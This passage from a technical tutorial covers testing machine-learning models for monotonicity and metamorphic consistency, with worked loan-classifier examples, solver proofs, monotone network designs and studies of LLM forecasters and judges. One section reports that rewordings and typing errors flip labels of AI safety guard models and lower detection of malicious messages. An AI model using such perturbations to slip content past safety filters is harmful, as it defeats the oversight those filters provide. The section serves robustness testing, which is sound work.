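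However, verification-based testing missed violations in nine models where at least one of the random methods found them. All three methods succeeded on only 26 models. The nine missed models all came from two datasets on which the classifiers had low accuracy, below 30% on one of them, and the decision trees seem to have imitated these models badly. At least 77 of the 90 models were therefore not monotone, and it is unknown whether the other 13 were. Testers who have time should also run a random method, since the two approaches fail on different models.

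The experiments compared labels rather than scores, so they would have missed a score that falls without crossing a threshold. One way to address this is to divide the score into, say, 20 bands and treat them as ordered labels. The same group later built a more general tool for testing other properties that a user specifies, described in *MLCheck* (Sharma, Demir and colleagues, 2021).

### Which number to report

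The share of violating pairs is the easiest measure to compute, but it is easy to misread because it depends on which pairs are compared. For the loan classifier it ranged from 5.1% to 36.9%. A related measure uses each case's whole curve, which is the output at every value of the feature with the rest of the record fixed. *Talking Trees* (2025) defines an index as the share of cases whose curve never goes the wrong way minus the share whose curve does, so an index of 0.9 means that 5% of cases have a violation. The loan classifier gets −1, the worst possible value, because every applicant's curve peaks at an income of 1 and then falls. This is consistent with the 16.7% for small steps, which counts only the applicants whose score would fall with a small rise in income. The index counts every applicant whose score would fall anywhere on the curve.

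Neither measure reflects how large the falls are. For predicted survival, which should never rise over time, *Tabular Foundation Models Can Do Survival Analysis* (2026) reports both the share of cases with a violation and the average size of the largest violation in those cases. For a lender, the most useful size is the largest drop from any point on the curve to any later point. If the lender accepts incomes up to 3, the loan score drops by 2.0, from 1.4 to −0.6. Comparing only neighbouring incomes, 0.1 apart, would give a largest drop of 0.1.

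Researchers in theoretical computer science prefer the distance to the nearest monotone function, which is the smallest share of inputs whose labels must change to remove every violation. With debt at 0.6, the smallest repair is to approve everyone with an income of 1.9 or more, which changes 2.9% of the decisions. Refusing the people with lower incomes instead would change 26.2%. The distance depends on how common each income is, but not on how the tester makes pairs.

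Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025) restate a lower bound on this distance as a lemma in *Boolean function monotonicity testing requires (almost) n^(1/2) queries*. A repair must change at least one label in each violating pair, so if no two pairs share an input, it must change at least as many labels as there are pairs. Among 1,000 applicants with a debt of 0.6, about 29 have incomes above 1.9, and each can form a violating pair with a different approved applicant who earns less. No two of these pairs share an applicant, so any repair must change at least one label for each of them, or about 29 in total.

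For one feature, a tester can calculate the distance to monotonicity along each applicant's curve and average the results. This is much harder when several features must be monotone at once, because repairing one can break another. For yes/no features, *Approximating the Distance to Monotonicity of Boolean Functions* (Pallavoor, Raskhodnikova and Waingarten, 2019) gives an efficient method whose estimate can be off by a factor of roughly √n, where n is the number of features. With 30 features, that factor is more than five.

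The lender requires that the score never fall, so one confirmed counterexample is enough to fail the classifier. The report should print the counterexample's two inputs in full so that anyone can rerun them. The size of the largest drop probably matters most for deciding how urgent the repair is.

### Averages that hide the fault

Many developers use a partial dependence plot to check whether a model's output moves in the required direction as a feature increases. They set the feature to the same value in every record, average the model's outputs, and repeat this for other values. The average can hide violations. If the score rises by 1 point per unit of income for 90% of applicants and falls by 2 points for the other 10%, the average still rises by 0.7 points, so the plot shows no violation.

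Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, show an extreme case in which averaging hides opposite effects. They simulated 1,000 records in which the outcome rises by 5 per unit of one feature for about half the records and falls by 5 for the rest, depending on the sign of a second feature. A tree-based model learned this pattern, but its partial dependence plot was nearly flat. They propose drawing a separate curve for each record. On Boston housing data, the average curve was also mostly flat, but predicted prices rose with the age of the homes in some districts and fell in others.

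The loan classifier is an easy case. Its score is a function of income minus debt, so all the curves have the same shape at different heights and the average shows the drop too. A tester can't assume this for a larger network, where features interact. Thousands of records produce too many curves to inspect by eye, but a program can list the ones that fall.

### Counterexamples that resemble nobody

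A solver or a random generator may return a violating pair that includes an applicant aged 19 with 40 years of employment. The pair still breaks the requirement as written if the lender's website would accept that application, since some real forms are mistyped or fraudulent. If the website would reject it, the tester should add the same validity rule to the search and run it again. The pair may still point to a real fault among similar inputs, so it's worth changing the same feature step by step in the most similar real records.

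Changing one feature at a time can also create contradictory inputs, so the tester has to recompute dependent features such as the debt-to-income ratio, as in a noise test. Some of Abbas and colleagues' pairs may be contradictory because the highest stage in their data, carcinoma in situ, also has its own field. Moving a patient to that stage without changing that field could describe an impossible tumour. Plotting individual curves doesn't solve this because, as *RHALE* (2023) points out, they have the same weakness as average plots when features are correlated.

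It is less clear what to do when changing one feature would normally change others. *Responsiveness Verification* (2025) tested predicted survival for simulated cancer patients under three assumptions about how the other features respond to a change in cancer status. Among patients aged 40 to 59, the violation rate was around 10% under one assumption and over 50% under the other two. Most violations under those two were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, so the gap may be smaller than it looks. Holding everything else fixed is still the best default for a lender, because it matches the rule staff would have to defend to an applicant. Anyone who uses another assumption should state it next to the result.

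### How many pairs are enough

A random search that finds no violations supports a limited conclusion. Property testing studies how many queries (runs of the model) it takes to distinguish a monotone function from one that is "ε-far" from monotone, meaning that it differs from every monotone function on more than a fraction ε of the inputs. Most of the theory covers functions with n yes/no features and two labels.

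*Testing Monotonicity* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and colleagues, 2000) analyses a very simple test, which draws a random input, picks a random feature, and compares the label with that feature set to "no" and to "yes". A monotone function always passes. If a function of n features is ε-far from monotone, each try finds a violation with probability at least on the order of ε/n, so a number of tries proportional to n/ε will probably find one.

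*On Monotonicity Testing and Boolean Isoperimetric type Theorems* (Khot, Minzer and Safra, 2015) describes a test that changes several features at once. The test picks a number from the series 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, up to about √n, and switches that many features from "no" to "yes". It needs roughly √n/ε² queries. As with the loan classifier, changing more features at once can reveal a reversal that smaller changes usually miss. Chen, Chen and colleagues proved in 2025 that no test can do much better than √n queries, even if it chooses each query based on earlier answers.

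For a classifier with 30 yes/no features, the two formulas give the following counts, leaving out constants and logarithmic factors:

| Share of labels that would have to change | n/ε | √n/ε² |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 300 | about 550 |
| 1% | 3,000 | about 55,000 |
| 0.1% | 30,000 | about 5.5 million |

The newer test is better only if ε is greater than 1/√n, or about 18% here. It is a major theoretical advance for functions with thousands of features, but a lender is better off with the simple test. According to *Improved Testing Algorithms for Monotonicity* (Dodis, Goldreich and colleagues, 1999), the number of queries grows with the logarithm of the number of values each feature can take, so 1,000 income levels instead of two would require about ten times as many queries.

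These results are of little use against small violations. If a classifier with 30 yes/no features has the wrong label for a single combination, ε is about one in a billion and n/ε is about 32 billion queries, while running the classifier on every possible input would take only 1.07 billion. Passing a random test only makes large violations unlikely, so a credit rule that must hold for every applicant has to be proved for the network itself.

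The query counts also assume that all combinations of features are equally likely. Similar counts hold for any independent features, but income, debt and age are not independent. Chen, Ferreira Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *Testable Testing*, explain that if the distribution is unknown, the number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features. They also studied tests that may give no answer when the inputs don't fit the assumption. Such tests need few queries for many other properties, but still need exponentially many for monotonicity.

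## Proving monotonicity or building it in

If a lender must ensure that no applicant's score ever falls when a given input rises, it can either prove that the trained network is monotone in that input or choose a design that can only learn functions that are.

### Checking every slope

Within each linear region of a ReLU network, the score has a constant slope in income. The score is continuous across regions, so it is non-decreasing in income exactly when none of these slopes is negative.

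In the loan classifier, the slope depends on which units are on. Let z₁ be 1 if income is above 0 and z₂ be 1 if income is above 1, and let both be 0 otherwise. Then

slope in income = 2·z₁ − 3·z₂

which gives 0 for incomes below 0, 2 between 0 and 1, and −1 above 1. The negative slope is the fault that the pair tests kept finding.

*Traversing the Local Polytopes of ReLU Neural Networks* (2021) describes a method that visits the pieces one by one and compares the signs of their slopes, which also shows where monotonicity fails. But a large network has too many pieces to visit. In *Certified Monotonic Neural Networks*, Liu, Han and colleagues (2020) instead look for the smallest slope with a mixed-integer solver, a program that optimises a linear formula in which some variables must be whole numbers. The network is monotone if the smallest slope is zero or more.

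The solver also has to know which combinations of z₁ and z₂ are possible. Otherwise it would choose z₁ = 0 and z₂ = 1 and report a slope of −3, which no applicant has. If the lender accepts incomes *a* from −3 to 3, these inequalities tie the switches to the income:

−3·(1 − z₁) ≤ a ≤ 3·z₁

−4·(1 − z₂) ≤ a − 1 ≤ 2·z₂

Setting z₁ = 0 forces income to be at most 0, and setting z₂ = 1 forces it to be at least 1, so the two settings can't occur together. The smallest slope among the remaining combinations is −1.

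Changing the weight from −3 to −2 repairs the classifier. The slope in income becomes 2·z₁ − 2·z₂, which is 0, 2 and 0 on the three stretches, so the score never falls as income rises. The slope in debt is −1 everywhere in both versions, as the lender requires. An applicant with an income of 2 and a debt of 0.6 now scores 1.4 instead of 0.4 and gets the loan.

Solvers save time by starting with an easier problem in which each switch can take any value between 0 and 1. For the repaired network this gives a smallest slope of −1.5, which is too low to rule out a negative slope. The solver then splits the problem on z₁. If z₁ = 1, the slope is 2 − 2·z₂, which can't be negative. If z₁ = 0, income is at most 0, so z₂ must also be 0 and the slope is 0, which completes the proof. In a larger network, a rough bound often rules out negative slopes for many switch combinations at once, and the solver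 can stop as soon as the bound reaches zero.

### Looking for a pair, or correcting the score

Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues (2020), in *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks*, use a different kind of solver, which determines whether a set of logical and linear conditions can all hold. They encode the network twice, once for each of two inputs that differ in only one feature, and check whether the input with the higher value can get the lower output. For the original loan classifier, the solver could return incomes of 1 and 2. For the repaired one, it would find that no such pair exists, which is also a proof that the classifier is monotonic in income.

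This search can be slow; on a network that predicts the fuel economy of cars, finding the pair with the largest violation took 48 minutes for one feature. Sivaraman and colleagues therefore propose correcting each prediction when the network makes it. For a given applicant, the solver finds the highest score the network gives at the same or a lower income, with everything else fixed, and that score replaces the original. The corrected function, called the upper envelope, is always monotone. This search is much smaller because one of the two inputs is already known, and it added only a few seconds per prediction.

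There is also a lower envelope, which uses the lowest score at the same or a higher income. For the loan classifier, the upper envelope gives exactly the same scores as the repaired network. But with incomes up to 3, the lower envelope gives everyone a score of −b, because the original score falls back to −b at an income of 3, so the result is monotone but ignores income. Sivaraman and colleagues choose whichever envelope does better on the training data, which would probably avoid this problem.

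A lender who uses an envelope has to run the solver for every decision, which takes longer for larger networks. The other tests should also include the envelope, since applicants never see the uncorrected score.

### How large a network can be

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) shows that checking whether a ReLU network is monotone is co-NP-complete. The problem is in co-NP because a "no" answer has short evidence that can be checked quickly, namely one pair of inputs that violates monotonicity. "Complete" means that a fast method for this problem would give a fast method for every problem in co-NP. No such method exists unless P equals NP, which is an open question. Wurm credits the result for ReLU networks to an earlier paper, *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025), and adds a construction that needs only ReLU units.

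The construction turns a logic puzzle into a network. From a formula with yes/no variables, Wurm builds a network g that outputs 0 everywhere if the formula has no solution and reaches 1 for some input if it has one. An extra input t, between 0 and 1, then gives

M = ReLU(g − t)

If g is always 0, M is also always 0 and therefore monotone in t. If g reaches 1 somewhere, raising t lowers M there. A program that checks whether M is monotone would therefore also determine whether the puzzle has a solution.

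Certifying robustness has the same complexity as certifying monotonicity, so Wurm concludes that the same solvers apply to both. In practice, monotonicity is often harder to prove, because a robustness proof usually covers a small neighbourhood of one input, while a monotonicity proof must cover every input the lender accepts. Liu and colleagues make the same point.

In 2020, researchers proved monotonicity in under 4 seconds for networks with one hidden layer of 100 units, on a computer with 48 processor cores. They considered exact solutions impractical at around 1,000 on-off variables. Today's solvers are probably faster, but an exact proof still suits a small credit model much better than a large image network.

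The slope method needs much more computation for deep networks, because the slope is a sum over all the paths from input to output. Three hidden layers of 20 units have 20³ = 8,000 paths, and Liu and colleagues' formula needs an extra variable for each. They expect that solvers could not finish checking such a network within an hour. Searching for a pair of inputs that violates monotonicity avoids this growth because two copies of the network need only 120 switches, although the search can still take a long time.

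Liu and colleagues split a deep network into two-layer blocks and prove that each block is monotone, which makes the whole network monotone because a chain of monotone functions is monotone. A monotone network can still fail this check if two consecutive blocks each reverse the direction, since neither block passes on its own. Developers therefore have to train the network so that every block passes.

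### Why a training penalty isn't a guarantee

To get a network that passes, Liu and colleagues add a penalty for negative slopes to the training error:

total = error + λ · average of max(0, −slope)²

They estimate the average from 1,024 random inputs at each training step. After training, the solver checks the network. If the proof fails, they multiply λ by ten and train again.

The penalty alone usually leaves some violation, because training trades it off against accuracy. Suppose the data favour a slope of −1 for high incomes, and the error grows with the squared distance from that slope. Training then chooses the slope m that minimises (m + 1)² + λm², which is

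m = −1 / (1 + λ)

With λ = 1 the slope is −0.5, with λ = 10 it is −0.09, and with λ = 100 it is −0.01. It never reaches zero. Liu and colleagues had the same experience: the smallest slope always ended slightly below zero until they added a safety margin. (Their printed formula, max(b, −slope)² with a small positive b, would actually tolerate slopes down to −b. A programmer should use max(0, b − slope)².)

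Random sampling can also miss small regions. Suppose the score falls only where each of five features lies within a particular tenth of its range. That region is 1/100,000 of the input space, so drawing 1,024 random inputs per training step would hit it in about one step out of a hundred. Many methods compute the penalty only on training records, which gives even less protection where records are sparse. In Tan's experiments on simulated credit histories, models trained with a penalty still violated monotonicity.

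Sivaraman and colleagues instead added counterexamples to the training data. On average, this removed 62% of the counterexamples on test data, which is an improvement but would not satisfy a rule that allows none.

The penalty's formula is also worth reading before relying on the penalty. *DIM* (Salim, Yu and Zhao, 2025) fits a straight line to the network's predictions for each feature, sorts the records by prediction, and penalises the network wherever its predictions rise more slowly than the line. The paper reports better accuracy with modest penalties. However, this method would penalise the repaired loan classifier for being flat above an income of 1, which is allowed. It would also give no penalty to a one-feature network whose prediction falls in a straight line, because the network would match its own fitted line, even though its prediction moves in the wrong direction everywhere.

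### Designs that can't go the wrong way

The simplest monotone design reverses the sign of features that should lower the output, such as debt, and makes all the weights zero or positive. Raising any input to a layer then never lowers that layer's outputs, so the same holds for the whole network. Standard training methods can still be used if each weight is the square or absolute value of an unconstrained parameter.

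Non-negative weights are sufficient for monotonicity but not necessary. The repaired loan classifier has a weight of −2 on one of its income units and is still monotone, because that unit only switches on where another unit adds at least as much as it subtracts. In four networks that Liu and colleagues had proved monotone, between 28% and 43% of the paths from input to output had a negative product of weights.

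No network of ordinary ReLU units with non-negative weights can compute the repaired loan score, because such networks produce only convex functions, whose slope never decreases. The repaired score rises with income and then levels off, so its slope falls from 2 back to 0. This is a serious limitation, since a lender would often expect extra income to matter less and less.

Min-max networks avoid the problem. They compute several linear functions with non-negative weights, take the smallest within each group, and then take the largest of the results. The repaired loan score has this form:

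s = max(min(2a, 2), 0) − b

A min-max network with enough linear functions can approximate any monotone function. The original version was hard to train, but a smoother version from 2024 does noticeably better.

A lattice stores a learned score at each point of a grid and interpolates between them. It is monotone in income if no stored score is lower than its neighbour at the next-lower income. A grid with incomes of −3, 0, 1 and 3 and scores of 0, 0, 2 and 2 is enough to represent the repaired classifier at zero debt. With 30 features, even two grid points per feature make over a billion points, so deep lattice networks combine many small lattices.

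Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025), in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, showed how to keep non-negative weights without being restricted to convex functions. ReLU is flat on the left, and its mirror image, min(0, x), is flat on the right. If the layers alternate between activations that level off on the left and on the right, four layers are enough to approximate any monotone function. With both kinds, the income part of the repaired score needs no negative weights:

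min(0, 2·ReLU(a) − 2) + 2

Sartor and colleagues also proved that four layers of ordinary ReLU units work if all the weights are zero or negative. Two reversals cancel out, so the network is still monotone, and they have the same effect as switching to the mirror-image activation. For example, 2 − ReLU(2 − 2·ReLU(a)) is again the income part of the repaired score. It is still unknown whether activations that never level off, such as leaky ReLU, can also work. These theorems show that suitable weights exist, but training may not find them. Sartor and colleagues found that networks with sign constraints were sensitive to their starting weights, so they developed a layer that accepts weights of either sign and adjusts the activation to match.

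### What the constraint costs

Researchers usually compare monotone networks on the same few datasets. COMPAS contains the criminal records of 6,172 people arrested in Florida, and the task is to predict who will reoffend within two years. Predicted risk must rise with each of four features that count earlier offences. The loan default data come from LendingClub, an American lender, and have five monotone features, including income and credit score. In the heart disease data, predicted risk must rise with blood pressure and cholesterol.

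The figures below are from Liu, Sivaraman, Sartor and their colleagues, and from *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026). The networks in that paper use a learned rising curve on every connection instead of a single weight.

| Model | COMPAS | Loan default | Heart disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained network | – | – | 85% |
| The same network, retrained, with an envelope | – | – | 86% |
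| Monotone XGBoost | 68.5% | 63.7% | – |
| Penalty and proof | 68.8% | 65.2% | – |
| Non-negative weights, sigmoid activation | 69.3% | 65.2% | 89% |
| Deep lattice network | 67.9% | 65.1% | 86% |
| Min-max network, original | 67.8% | 64.9% | 75% |
| Min-max network, smooth | 69.5% | 65.4% | 88.5% |
| Sartor and colleagues | 69.5% | 65.4% | 94% |
| Krasnov and colleagues | 69.6% | 65.5% | 89.6% |

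Only the heart disease column includes an unconstrained network, and there the constraint did not reduce accuracy. The 85% and 86% come from the same study and are well within each other's error margins. The 94% comes from a different study, so it isn't evidence that the constraint adds nine points. For COMPAS and loan default, the table can be used to rank the monotone designs but not to measure how monotonicity affects accuracy.

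Even the ranking is uncertain, because all the COMPAS results lie within two points of each other. Liu and colleagues' COMPAS test set has 1,235 people, so an accuracy of 69% has a standard error of about 1.3 points, though the error is somewhat smaller when comparing two models on the same people. The choice of activation may matter as much as the choice of design. Liu and colleagues got only 67.3% from a network with non-negative weights, against 69.3% for the sigmoid version in the table.

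*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (Koklev, 2025) provides better evidence on how much monotonicity constraints reduce performance, though for tree models instead of networks. Koklev trained three popular tree-based methods on five credit datasets, with and without constraints, using the same data splits and range of settings. The constraints lowered AUC by a relative 0 to 2.9%, roughly, so at worst an AUC of 0.80 would fall to about 0.78. The loss was typically below 0.2% on large datasets and highest on smaller datasets with many constrained features.

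A lender with hundreds of thousands of past loans can probably enforce monotonicity with almost no loss of accuracy. Tan objects that unconstrained models are the wrong comparison. Many lenders already use trees constrained to be monotone, applied to monotone summaries of a borrower's history, so a new monotone network should have to beat those. On the loan default data in the table, every network is more accurate than monotone XGBoost.

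### What a proof leaves open

A proof of monotonicity doesn't show that the required direction is right. If a hospital had required asthma to lower the predicted risk of dying from pneumonia, a solver could have certified a network that met the requirement. Sivaraman and colleagues warn that their method can just as easily enforce monotonicity on features that shouldn't have it. Koklev leaves a feature unconstrained when the evidence about its direction is mixed, and checks that numerical codes run in a meaningful order. Employment coded from 1 for "over ten years" to 5 for "unemployed" needs the opposite constraint from employment recorded in years.

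Preprocessing can also break monotonicity. Suppose a network's predicted risk provably rises with the change in a borrower's balance since last month. A borrower who owed €5,000 last month and owes €6,000 now has a change of €1,000. If she had owed €6,000 in both months, the change would be zero and her predicted risk would be lower, although she would have owed more. Standardisation is harmless because it keeps values in order. Preprocessing can even help, since capping every income at 1 first makes the original loan classifier give the same scores as the repaired one.

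The same raw value may also enter the network twice. If a lender uses both income and the debt-to-income ratio, a raise changes both. A proof that the score never falls as income rises with the ratio held fixed doesn't cover that raise, so the lender also needs a proof that a lower ratio never reduces the score. Proofs about reported incomes also don't cover a blank income field, which may score higher than a low income.

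A design that guarantees monotonicity in theory can still fail if the software implements it incorrectly, as the violations in LightGBM's constrained models showed. A quick search for violating pairs, run on the whole system from the raw application to the final score, can catch programming errors and faulty preprocessing.

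## Checking consistency when the right answer is unknown

A monotonicity test compares two outputs, and the same method can test many other properties. Software engineers have long used it on programs whose answers are hard to check.

Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) named the method in *Metamorphic Testing*. One of their examples is a program that finds the shortest route between two points in a network. If the network is large, nobody can tell whether the program's answer is correct. But if every link works in both directions, the shortest distance from *a* to *c* must equal the distance from *c* to *a*, so the tester swaps the two ends and runs the program again. If it returns 34 from *c* to *a* and 31 from *a* to *c*, it contains an error.

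A rule of this kind is called a metamorphic relation. If the inputs x₁ and x₂ are related in a certain way, then their correct outputs y₁ and y₂ must be related in a certain way:

P(x₁, x₂) ⇒ Q(y₁, y₂)

Monotonicity in income means that if input x₂ has a higher income than input x₁ and the same debt, the classifier's output for x₂ (y₂) should not be lower than its output for x₁ (y₁). If it is lower, at least one of the two outputs is wrong.

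### Requirements and expectations

*Testing and Validating Machine Learning Classifiers by Metamorphic Testing* (Xie, Ho and colleagues, 2010) lists 11 relations for programs that learn to classify. Testing most of them involves changing the training data, retraining the classifier and checking whether it still gives a test case the same label. The researchers separated relations that the algorithm must satisfy, where a violation reveals a defect in the software, from those that users would merely expect it to satisfy, where a violation may not.

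Removing a label from the training data is an example of the second kind. A nearest-neighbour classifier finds the *k* training examples most similar to a new case and chooses their most common label. Suppose *k* is 7 and the neighbours have the labels A, A, A, B, B, C and C, so the answer is A. Deleting all examples labelled C can change this answer, even though C didn't win. The next two nearest examples replace the deleted neighbours, and if both are labelled B, a program working exactly as designed will answer B.

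Keeping the same prediction after a change of units is closer to a true requirement, and Xie and colleagues treat it as one for nearest neighbours. But with the plain distance formula they print, multiplying a single feature by 100 would make it dominate the distance, so the relation holds only if the software first puts all features on a common scale.

They tested two algorithms in Weka, a popular machine learning package. The nearest-neighbour program violated some expectations but no requirements. The naive Bayes classifier, which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent, violated requirements. It rounded continuous values too coarsely, so shifting or rescaling a feature could change the predicted label. It also gave some probability to labels that never occurred in the training data, and sometimes predicted them.

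Fewer relations are strict for neural networks, because training involves chance:

| Change | Expected result | Status for a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Send the same debt in another unit | Same score | Requirement for the whole system |
| Reorder the applicants in a batch, or enter one twice | Same score for each applicant | Requirement, apart from rounding |
| Retrain with the features in another order | Same labels | Plausible, but the random starting weights now fall on different features |
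| Retrain with every record duplicated | Same labels | Plausible, but training takes different steps |
| Reword a sentence | Same label | Plausible, if the meaning really stays the same |

For the two retraining relations, the tester can first retrain a few times on unchanged data with new random seeds and count how many predicted labels change. The results after reordering or duplicating the data suggest a fault only if clearly more labels change than in these baseline runs.

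The strict relations catch expensive mistakes, even though they look trivial. The loan classifier gives an applicant with an income of 0.8 and a debt of €24,000 a score of 0.1, and the applicant is refused. Suppose a broker's form sends debts in thousands of euros and the lender's software doesn't convert them. The software then treats the debt as €24, the score becomes 3.1 and the applicant gets the loan. A tester who submits the same application through this form and one that sends debts in euros will find the fault without knowing whether the applicant should get a loan.

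### Invariance and direction in text

*Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) applied metamorphic relations to language software with a method and tool called CheckList. An invariance test changes the input in a way that should not affect the label, such as adding a typing error or replacing a city name. A directional test makes a change that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" to a tweet about an airline should not make its predicted sentiment more positive. A third type, the minimum functionality test, uses simple sentences with known labels.

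A toy classifier shows how to count failures. It sorts a bank's messages into complaints and other messages by adding up points for words: 2 for "overcharged", 1 each for "fee" and "late", and −1 for "thanks". It labels a message a complaint if the score is above 0.5. The invariance test swaps two neighbouring letters in one word. The directional test adds "Thanks for nothing", which should never lower the score.

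| Message | Original score | Typing error | Score | Score with "Thanks for nothing" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I was overcharged | 2 | overchagred | 0 | 1 |
| The fee is wrong | 1 | worng | 1 | 0 |
| My card came a month late, thanks | 0 | tahnks | 1 | −1 |
| Please update my address | 0 | addrses | 0 | −1 |
| Late fee again | 2 | efe | 1 | 1 |

The typing error changes the label of the first and third messages, so the invariance test has a failure rate of 2/5, or 40%. Typing errors in different words would have given a different rate, so a real test needs several random errors per message and hundreds of messages. In the directional test, the score falls for all five messages, so the failure rate is 100%, although only the second message's label changes.

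The writer of the third message is evidently complaining, so the original label was wrong, and the typing error happened to change it to the right one.

Ribeiro and colleagues ran such tests on the sentiment services that three large companies were selling in late 2019:

| Change to a tweet | Microsoft | Google | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap two neighbouring letters | 5.6% | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Replace a place name | 7.0% | 20.8% | 14.8% |
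| Add a negative phrase (fails if sentiment rises by more than 0.1) | 0.8% | 34.6% | 5.0% |

These services have changed a great deal since then, so the figures are out of date, but the method still works on any text classifier. A team responsible for a commercial sentiment model also used CheckList to find new faults in it, even though the model had already been tested extensively and had paying customers.

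### When no person can supply the answer

Labelling tweets is expensive but possible, whereas for some questions no person can provide a reliable label. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) tested models on three such tasks: evaluating chess positions, forecasting events and making legal decisions.

One chess test used Leela Chess Zero, a program far stronger than any human player. It rates a position from −1 (certain loss) to 1 (certain win). If there are no pawns and no castling, rotating or mirroring the board doesn't change the game, so the rating should stay the same. Across 200,000 random positions of this kind, the ratings differed by more than 0.25 in 0.6% of cases and by more than 0.5 in 0.09%, or about 180 positions. For each of those 180, at least one of Leela's ratings was badly wrong, which a beginner could verify. Letting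 Leela search eight times as many continuations reduced the number of failures by a factor of only 3 to 6.6.

Researchers asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to forecast events years in the future. The probabilities that an event will and will not happen must add up to 1, for example, and a reworded question should get the same answer. GPT-4 broke the first rule by more than 0.2 in 10.9% of cases and the second in 12.5%, while GPT-3.5 did so in 52.6% and 30.8%. The researchers also repeated identical questions to measure randomness, which accounted for less than a fifth of the large discrepancies between rewordings.

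GPT-4 failed the Bayes' rule check in 58.8% of cases, but this check had a stricter threshold than the rewording test. Bayes' rule says that P(A given B) · P(B) must equal P(B given A) · P(A). Fluri and colleagues took the square root of the difference between the two products before comparing it with 0.2, so a difference of just over 0.04 counted as a failure. Products of 0.20 and 0.15 would fail, although two forecasts that far apart would easily pass the rewording test. The 58.8% therefore doesn't show that GPT-4 was five times worse at Bayes' rule than at the other checks.

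The researchers also told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite. Failures on opposite questions fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%. Developers who train a model to pass one check should therefore keep testing the others.

In the legal task, GPT-3.5 decided whether to grant bail to 1,560 real suspects, and the researchers then edited the suspects' criminal records to make them better or worse. In 78 cases (5%), the model refused bail at first but granted it after the record was made worse. These are monotonicity violations, and a tester can see that something is wrong without knowing the right bail decision. All these models are now old, but the checks are still useful because they don't depend on the tester knowing more than the model.

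### Safety filters and ordinary wording

Many chatbots rely on a second model, called a guard model, that classifies messages or answers as safe or unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, tested six of them by having a small language model reword answers without changing their meaning. They counted the answers for which at least one rewording changed the label, in three groups according to the original score, which runs from 0 (unsafe) to 1 (safe). These are the results for the three larger models:

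| Guard model | Score up to 0.25 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | Score from 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0% | 83.3% | 0.25% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0% | 23.6% | 0.06% |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9% | 50.0% | 0.58% |

Changes in the middle group are expected because those scores are near the threshold of 0.5. Changes in the first column are more worrying because the models seemed confident about those answers. However, any model looks worse on this measure as the number of rewordings grows. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of changing the label, 15 rewordings would change it at least once for 54% of answers. A tester should also report the share of individual rewordings that change the label.

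David, Fomin and LeVi (2026) found in *Latent Undertow* that about three everyday typing errors per message lowered the share of malicious messages one detector caught from 97.4% to 85.4%, with the threshold set for 1% false alarms on clean messages.

A realistic number of errors is hard to determine. *PL-Guard* (2025), a benchmark of 900 Polish texts for testing safety classifiers, includes a version with typing errors, altered accents and scanning errors. Each text in that version has a random number of errors, from 1 to 20. Twenty errors could make a short message unreadable but may be harmless in a long one, so a tester should report results by errors per word.

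Classifiers can also react to particular words more than to meaning. *Lost in Moderation* (2025), an audit of commercial moderation services, reports that the services rely too heavily on words that name a group of people. They often flag harmless posts that contain such a word and have trouble detecting hateful posts that describe the group another way. Invariance tests should therefore reword harmless texts as well as harmful ones.

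### Language models as judges

Developers increasingly use language models as judges that read another model's answer and return a label or score. A judge is a classifier whose instructions are part of the input, so rewording the instructions is a natural invariance test.

The difficulty is that a judge may give different verdicts even when nothing changes. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, dealt with this by sending each item to the same judge four times, twice with each of two instructions. One pair asks "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following statement accurate?" The cost of rewording is the agreement between different instructions minus the agreement between identical ones. They tested 25 judges on 880 items, and these are the averages over the judges with reliable enough repeats:

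| Task | Change in agreement from rewording |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | −18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | −5.7 points |
| Choose the better of two answers | −4.5 points |
| Choose the more relevant of two passages | −3.4 points |

Much of the large effect on coherence comes from the five-point scale, which gives a judge more ways to differ. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged the marks into high and low, the loss shrank to 7.4 points.

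Subtracting the noise can also make an erratic judge look stable. One DeepSeek judge gave the same coherence rating 63.0% of the time with identical instructions and 62.8% with reworded ones. The difference was only 0.2 points because the judge was already so inconsistent that rewording could hardly make it worse. The researchers therefore ignored results where agreement on identical instructions was below 90%.

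Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, found a much larger effect with five versions of each instruction and five models. They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If two judges each say "yes" at random 90% of the time, they agree on 82% of items by chance (0.9² + 0.1²). An observed agreement of 90% then gives a kappa of only (0.90 − 0.82)/(1 − 0.82), or 0.44. Chance agreement matters most for yes/no questions. In the study, verdicts on these questions were identical more often than marks on longer scales, but their kappa was lower.

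Kappa was 0.89 with identical instructions but fell to between 0.24 and 0.40 with reworded ones, depending on which of the paper's averages one uses. Human annotators using the same reworded instructions reached 0.80.

The two studies are hard to compare because one reports raw agreement between two instructions and the other reports chance-corrected agreement among five. The instructions in the second study may also have differed more in meaning, since people rated their equivalence at 76 out of 100 on average. Bellibatlu and colleagues checked only formal features of their instructions, such as whether both versions allowed the same answers, and did not have anyone rate whether they meant the same thing. Both studies still found more disagreement than noise explains. Taking a majority vote over repeated runs may not remove this disagreement. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) ran two equivalent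 instructions 20 times each on ten questions, and the wording changed the majority verdict on several of them.

### What an inconsistency proves

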